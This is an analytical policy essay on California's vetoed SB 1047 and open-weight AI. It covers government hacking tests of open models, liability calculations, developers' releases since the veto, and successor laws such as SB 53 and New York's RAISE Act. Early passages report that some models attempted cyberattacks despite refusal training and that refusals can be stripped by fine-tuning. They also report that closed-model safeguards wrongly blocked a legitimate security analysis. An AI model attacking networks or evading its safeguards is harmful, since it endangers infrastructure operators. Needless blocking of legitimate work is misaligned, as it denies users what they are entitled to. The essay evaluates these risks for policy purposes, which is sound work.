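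The institutes inferred that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gives it a way in. K3 succeeded in one attempt in ten, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attacker should face both at a power company. The result falls well short of showing that K3 could cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. With this result, a covered developer would still have had to investigate further before publishing.

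These government tests are weaker than OpenAI's in one respect. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place. AISI did not try hard to bring out the models' full ability, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The refusals hardly interfered. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten exercises in writing working attacks, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards. The evidence the bill called for could therefore be obtained for a leading open model, but outsiders had to gather much of it, some of it only after release.

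An open release can still add risk even if open models lag closed ones by several months, because a closed model with the same ability comes with monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found and banned accounts using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons work. Anthropic could do this because Claude ran on a system it oversaw. An open model therefore gives new help to a criminal whom a closed developer would have caught, even when a stronger closed model exists.

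The same report also describes how Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it. A developer defending a release could have cited this as evidence of a benefit that hosting would not provide.

### Why biology is harder to measure

The institutes' 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and K3 cover biology in much less depth. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI cautioned that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other fields. The most direct evidence on particular open models in biology therefore comes from developers such as OpenAI and Reflection.

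Current models look alarming if judged by test scores alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models it had tested, which have consistently been closed, outperformed scientists with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the leading models score about 52% on a widely used virology test, while experts score about 22%. The same paper finds that models give a large amount of help with information and substantial help with design, but that their help with carrying out a whole project is low and uncertain, so a person who receives excellent instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

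Trials with people come closer to what SB 1047 would have required. Researchers give some participants access to a model and others none, then compare how well they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these trials as one of the three main methods, along with automated tests and attacks by experts. It calls the field methodologically immature, partly because testers often disclose little about how they worked.

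Small trials also produce weak evidence. In a trial with two groups of 10 volunteers, for example, 2 might succeed without the model and 5 with it. The model may have more than doubled the success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about one time in six, so the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. A developer could not fairly present that result as proof that the model adds little risk. It would need to test far more participants or cautiously assume that the apparent effect was real.

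### Two cases for an open developer

A covered model could be large but no better than what people can already download, as Grok 3 would probably be. Its developer could remove the refusals, fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, compare it with existing open models treated the same way, and pay an outside group to repeat the most important tests. OpenAI did most of this for gpt-oss with methods available in 2025. The evidence would not be certain, and in biology it would rely heavily on proxies, but SB 1047's reasonable care standard did not require certainty.

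A developer whose tests reveal a serious new ability would be in a different position. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If open models kept trailing by four to seven months, one would match them between August and November, although AISI warned that its figures do not predict this. A developer about to publish such a model could not rely on refusals, and nobody has shown that filtering works for hacking. A staged release would give defenders time to prepare, as AISI says the lag between closed and open models does. Until those preparations had lowered the risk enough, the developer would have had no reliable safeguard to show a court, and section 22603(c) would probably have barred it from releasing the weights.

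Such a developer may eventually have another option for biological risks. If filtering training data works in large models as it did in small ones, the developer could leave the most dangerous material out of training, confirm through hostile fine-tuning that the ability is missing and hard to restore, and publish a model that is deliberately worse at biology. It would have to decide this before training, because filtering cannot remove what a finished model has already learned, and a mistake might require another training run costing $100 million or more.

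## Whether liability would have deterred developers from releasing weights

A developer that could have complied with SB 1047 might still have kept its weights private for fear of a lawsuit. The deterrent effect would have depended on what the state could have won in court and how much of that injured people could already have won without the bill.

### What the attorney general could have won

Section 22606 of the California Legislature's enrolled text would have let the attorney general sue over the safety duties and named no other plaintiff, so injured people probably could not have sued under the bill itself. Some might have used a breach of the bill to support a claim under the state's unfair competition law, but that law mostly provides injunctions and refunds, and someone who downloads free weights has no payment to recover.

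The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The limit was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, based on market prices when the model was trained. A developer that skipped its yearly audit without causing such harm or risk would have faced no civil penalty, though a court could have ordered it to comply and to pay the state's legal costs.

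The penalty did not depend on a critical harm, because the bill set no minimum for "harm to property". Suppose a company published a covered model without reasonable safeguards against attacks on infrastructure, and a thief used it to break into a small firm's network and steal $50,000. The attorney general could have argued that the violation caused the theft and asked for several million dollars. The company would have answered that the bill's duties concerned catastrophes, and a judge could have awarded far less than the maximum penalty.

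Injunctions would have been less effective against open models than closed ones, because a court can order a company to stop hosting a dangerous model at any time but can do little about weights that thousands of people already have. To prevent an open release, the attorney general would have had to act beforehand, and the bill gave the office little warning. A developer's first statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release. Earlier warning could have come from the published safety protocol or from employees, whom the bill protected from retaliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told CalMatters in August 2024 that the bill would have prevented a 2022 breach of OpenAI's safety procedures or led an employee to report it promptly. After publishing its weights, a developer would have had little to fear from an injunction, except one against its next release.

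The bill also allowed "monetary damages" without specifying whose losses counted. A court might have limited them to the state's own costs, such as emergency services, or included all of the victims' losses. Punitive damages required proof of oppression, fraud or malice, which under California's Civil Code can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company that published a model after its own tests showed a serious danger would have been the obvious target for punitive damages.

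### A $100 million model and a $500 million harm

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on computing, about the minimum for the bill to cover a model, and criminals used the published weights to cause $500 million of damage, the bill's threshold for a critical harm. The table shows the most the state could have won. Punitive damages have no fixed limit, so the table sets them equal to the compensatory damages as an example.

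| What the state could have won | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, first violation | 10% of $100 million | Up to $10 million |
| Penalty, later violation | 30% of $100 million | Up to $30 million |
| Damages | The whole harm, on the widest reading | Up to $500 million |
| Punitive damages | Equal to the damages | $500 million |

A first penalty of $10 million would have been 2 percent of a $500 million harm. It would have stayed at $10 million if the harm had been $10 billion, because the limit rose only with the cost of training. For a model that cost about $700 million to train, as Grok 4 may have, the limits would have been $70 million for a first violation and $210 million for later ones.

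The bill did not specify whether several failures in one release counted as one violation. If the attorney general had proved three failures, such as a careless assessment, missing safeguards and a release at unreasonable risk, and each had counted separately, the penalty limits for the $100 million model might have totaled $70 million ($10 million + $30 million + $30 million). Even then, the damages would have been much larger than the penalties.

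A company deciding whether to release weights would also have considered the probability of harm and of being held liable for it. Suppose the release had a 0.1 percent chance of leading to the $500 million harm, and a court would then have a 50 percent chance of finding a violation. The expected damages would be $250,000 and the expected penalty $5,000, both small compared with a $100 million training cost. If testing had instead suggested a 5 percent chance of the harm, the expected damages would be $12.5 million. That might deter a company, but section 22603(c) might well have forbidden the release anyway at that level of risk.

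Averages like these don't fully capture developers' fear of liability. A single judgment of $500 million would bankrupt most startups, and a board may refuse even a small chance of that. Nobody in 2024 could say with confidence whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million, and at one in a million the expected damages would fall to $250.

### How much of this exposure was new

In its August 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties and injunctions "extraordinary remedies" that went well beyond existing tort law. It also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but do not determine what a developer owes. It is more useful to compare the bill with negligence claims against the developer, and the result depends on the event.

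| Event involving a $100 million open-weight model | Negligence claims without the bill | What SB 1047 would have added |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a power plant causes $500 million of injury and physical damage | Up to $500 million | A penalty of up to $10 million |
| An attack on a payment network costs businesses $500 million in income but damages nothing | Probably nothing | Perhaps $500 million in damages, and a penalty if lost income counts as harm to property |
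| Police stop the attackers just in time | Nothing | A penalty of up to $10 million if the violation posed an imminent risk |

In the first case, which the two sides argued about most, the bill would have added little to a developer's potential liability, because a court would have been very unlikely to let both the state and the victims collect for the same losses. In the second case, nearly all the potential liability would have been new if a court had let the state recover losses that the businesses themselves cannot recover under California's negligence rules. A judge might well have refused, and the critics described above did not rely on this case.

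The bill would have affected the odds of a successful suit more than the size of the damages, because the protocols, test records, audits and yearly statements it required would have been evidence. If these documents had raised the chance of a court finding fault from 20 to 40 percent, expected damages in the power plant case would have doubled from $100,000 to $200,000, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of the harm occurring. A careful developer's records would instead have lowered the chance of a court finding fault.

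A public plaintiff would have mattered least after a disaster, when private lawyers would have sued anyway, and more after a near miss or when losses were spread among thousands of people who each had too little at stake to sue.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that technology companies were frightened because the bill would hold them to the same standards as makers of other products. "Liability is alien to tech," he said. If he was right that companies had paid little attention to liability, the bill might have deterred some releases just by making their lawyers examine liability risks the companies already faced.

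### Licenses and subsidiaries

Open-weight developers usually publish under a license that disclaims responsibility for what users do. Meta's Llama license also required users to cover Meta's costs if their use of the model led someone else to sue it. Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided terms that waived liability under the bill or passed it on to users. Meta therefore could not have made users cover penalties or damages that the attorney general won under the bill, but it could still have asked them to pay if a victim had sued it for ordinary negligence.

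Losing the waivers and indemnities in their licenses would have hurt open developers less than it seems. A license doesn't bind victims who never accepted it, and criminals don't honor indemnities, so an indemnity is worth something only against a solvent business that built the model into a product. The clause voiding these terms applied equally to hosted services, but a company that charges for access can set aside some of the revenue for lawsuits, whereas free downloads bring in nothing.

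A large company could not easily have protected itself by publishing through a poorly funded subsidiary. Section 22606(c)(2) would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would have kept the state from recovering what it was owed. This clause would not have affected an independent nonprofit that trained its own model.

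### Which developers would have changed their plans

Meta had the most to lose from damages because it could afford to pay them. It also earned little directly from Llama to offset the legal risk. The paperwork alone would not have stopped a company of that size. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports the view that large companies such as Meta might write off the reporting requirements as a cost.

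A startup that depends on publishing weights has different incentives, because it would have no business if it stopped. It also cannot lose more than it owns, so a $500 million judgment is no worse for it than a $100 million one if either would bankrupt it. Liability might still have deterred it indirectly if investors preferred to fund closed companies. Mozilla, quoted in the same LexisNexis article, feared that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies.

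For a research coalition that trained one covered model, the certain cost of audits would have mattered more than the possible cost of penalties. If an audit cost $1 million a year (a hypothetical figure), ten years of audits would cost as much as the largest penalty for a first violation, and the coalition would have to pay for them even if nothing went wrong.

The bill would have deterred foreign developers least. The state could have sued a Chinese company with no assets in the United States but would have had trouble collecting. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in August 2024 that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. CalMatters noted that Chinese companies already held three of the top six places in a ranking Stoica had helped devise. The bill failed, and Chinese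 companies have since published most of the leading open models. The American share might have been even smaller under SB 1047, but the shift Stoica feared evidently happened without it.

SB 1047 would have most easily deterred the releases that mattered least to the company. For example, xAI would gain some goodwill by publishing Grok 3, which newer models have replaced, but under the bill it would also have taken on yearly audits, signed statements and a small chance of a very large lawsuit. A company could reasonably decide against such a release even if the model were harmless.

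### What developers have done since the veto

Meta's behavior is the most relevant because the bill's critics were mainly worried about Meta's future models. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out one of a list of catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks until it had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. No law required this, though Meta had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish something similar. The rule for withholding models resembles section 22603(c), but Meta judges its own compliance.

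Meta published the weights of Llama 4 two months later. In April 2026 it offered its next flagship, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Meta had been expected to stop publishing its best models because of SB 1047, but it kept Muse Spark closed even though the bill was not in force.

*California Governor Vetoes AI Regulation Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach* (Campus Technology, 2024) lists OpenAI among the companies that welcomed the veto. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 after testing whether it could be made dangerous. Its strongest models remain closed, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France have kept publishing theirs. Mistral works under the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of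 SB 1047's threshold, poses "systemic risk". That is some evidence that open developers can keep publishing under safety rules, but the Act relies on regulators' fines, and nobody can sue under it for the damage a model does.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of SB 1047. The bill never took effect, so there are no regulated developers to compare with unregulated ones. All the open models with compute estimates were too small for the bill to cover, so their release would have been exempt even if Newsom had signed it. Meta may have withheld Muse Spark's weights to earn money from the model, to keep rivals from copying it, or for safety reasons. If the bill had become law, the releases it deterred would have been hard to detect, since companies seldom announce the models they decide not to publish.

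The largest of the American companies publishing frontier models stopped doing so even though SB 1047 never became law. This weakens the forecast, implicit in some critics' writing, that large American companies would keep publishing such models unless California stopped them. It also suggests that a modest legal risk might have been enough to deter a company that already had commercial reasons to keep a model closed.

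### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom was concerned about open models before he vetoed the bill. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes more of his 17 September remarks about a "chilling effect", in which he said he wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness", and that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), his main worry is the state's lead in the industry: "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that." Roll Call reported that members of Congress from California, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had also written to him about the bill's likely effect on open-source software.

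*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the official explanation of the veto, doesn't mention open source, open weights or developers' liability. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that safety protocols must be adopted.

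His first objection would, if anything, lead to a law that is harder on open models. Kimi K2.5's size and cost would have put it outside SB 1047, but a law based on what models can do might have covered it. A law based on the setting in which people use a model would be easier on open developers, since it would put more of the duty on whoever deploys the model.

Google and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also praised the veto, so open developers were not alone in welcoming it. Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source had come "closer to taking a major blow than many people realize." Newsom may have privately agreed, and the September remarks suggest that he partly did, but he did not use this argument to justify the veto. He then commissioned a working group on frontier AI policy. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that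 SB 1047 would devastate the open-source community.

### The laws that followed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed an amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original RAISE bill was much closer to SB 1047 than the original SB 53 was.

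| Provision | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, enacted | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| General duty to put safeguards in place | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Training must cost more than $100 million | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The table's New York entries are based on several legal commentaries. The release ban and the audit were removed from the RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The ban had applied when deploying a model "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". JD Supra observed that the law left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation, and critics had made the same complaint about SB 1047. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing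 for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* called the safeguard and release duties "fundamentally different" from rules that only require a company to describe its risks. The final version adopted California's definition of covered models, which has no cost condition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The commentators attribute New York's retreat to alignment with California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) places the last-minute changes in the context of a debate over whether federal law should override state AI rules, which gave states a reason to avoid conflicting with one another. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that SB 53 carried out the working group's recommendations through a "very light-touch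 approach" based on transparency. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature then dropped a plan for audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These reasons apply to closed developers as much as to open ones, so the disappearance of the release ban is poor evidence that legislators had accepted the open-weight argument.

Still, the resulting law, SB 53, is much easier on open developers. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify and copy, so publishing weights is an ordinary way to deploy a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model, and companies with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Those companies must also describe how they secure weights, but only "unreleased"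 ones. The law has no shutdown requirement.

Developers' legal exposure is also far smaller. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, a tenth of SB 1047's cap for a first violation involving a $100 million model. The law provides no damages for harm a model causes. The penalty applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, so a small open developer must publish a short report but faces no civil penalty for failing to do so. Ordinary negligence law still applies to everyone.

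SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer can effectively ban itself from releasing some models. If Meta trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and its framework still promises to withhold dangerous models, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing a dangerous model. Meta could also change the framework, provided that it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

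In some ways SB 53 is broader than SB 1047. It has no minimum training cost, so more open models will fall under it as computing gets cheaper. It adds a developer's further training to the computing used for the original model, so it would probably cover a company that pushed a downloaded model past 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 left that case unclear. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, but unlike SB 1047, it does not count any foundation model, however small, as a public source.

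Releasing Grok 3 would have subjected xAI to the full duties of SB 1047. SB 53, by contrast, requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Grok 3 has been on the market since 2025, so xAI could probably publish its weights unchanged without a new report.

Audit requirements have since returned in Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

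Open-source organizations were less visible in the debate over SB 53 than they had been in 2024. The Assembly committee's September 2025 summary of positions lists Anthropic among the supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended. The summary does not list Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face or the AI Alliance. They may have found little to object to in a bill that let them publish what they liked, but the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the open-source community's views each year when it recommends changes to the definitions that set the law's scope.
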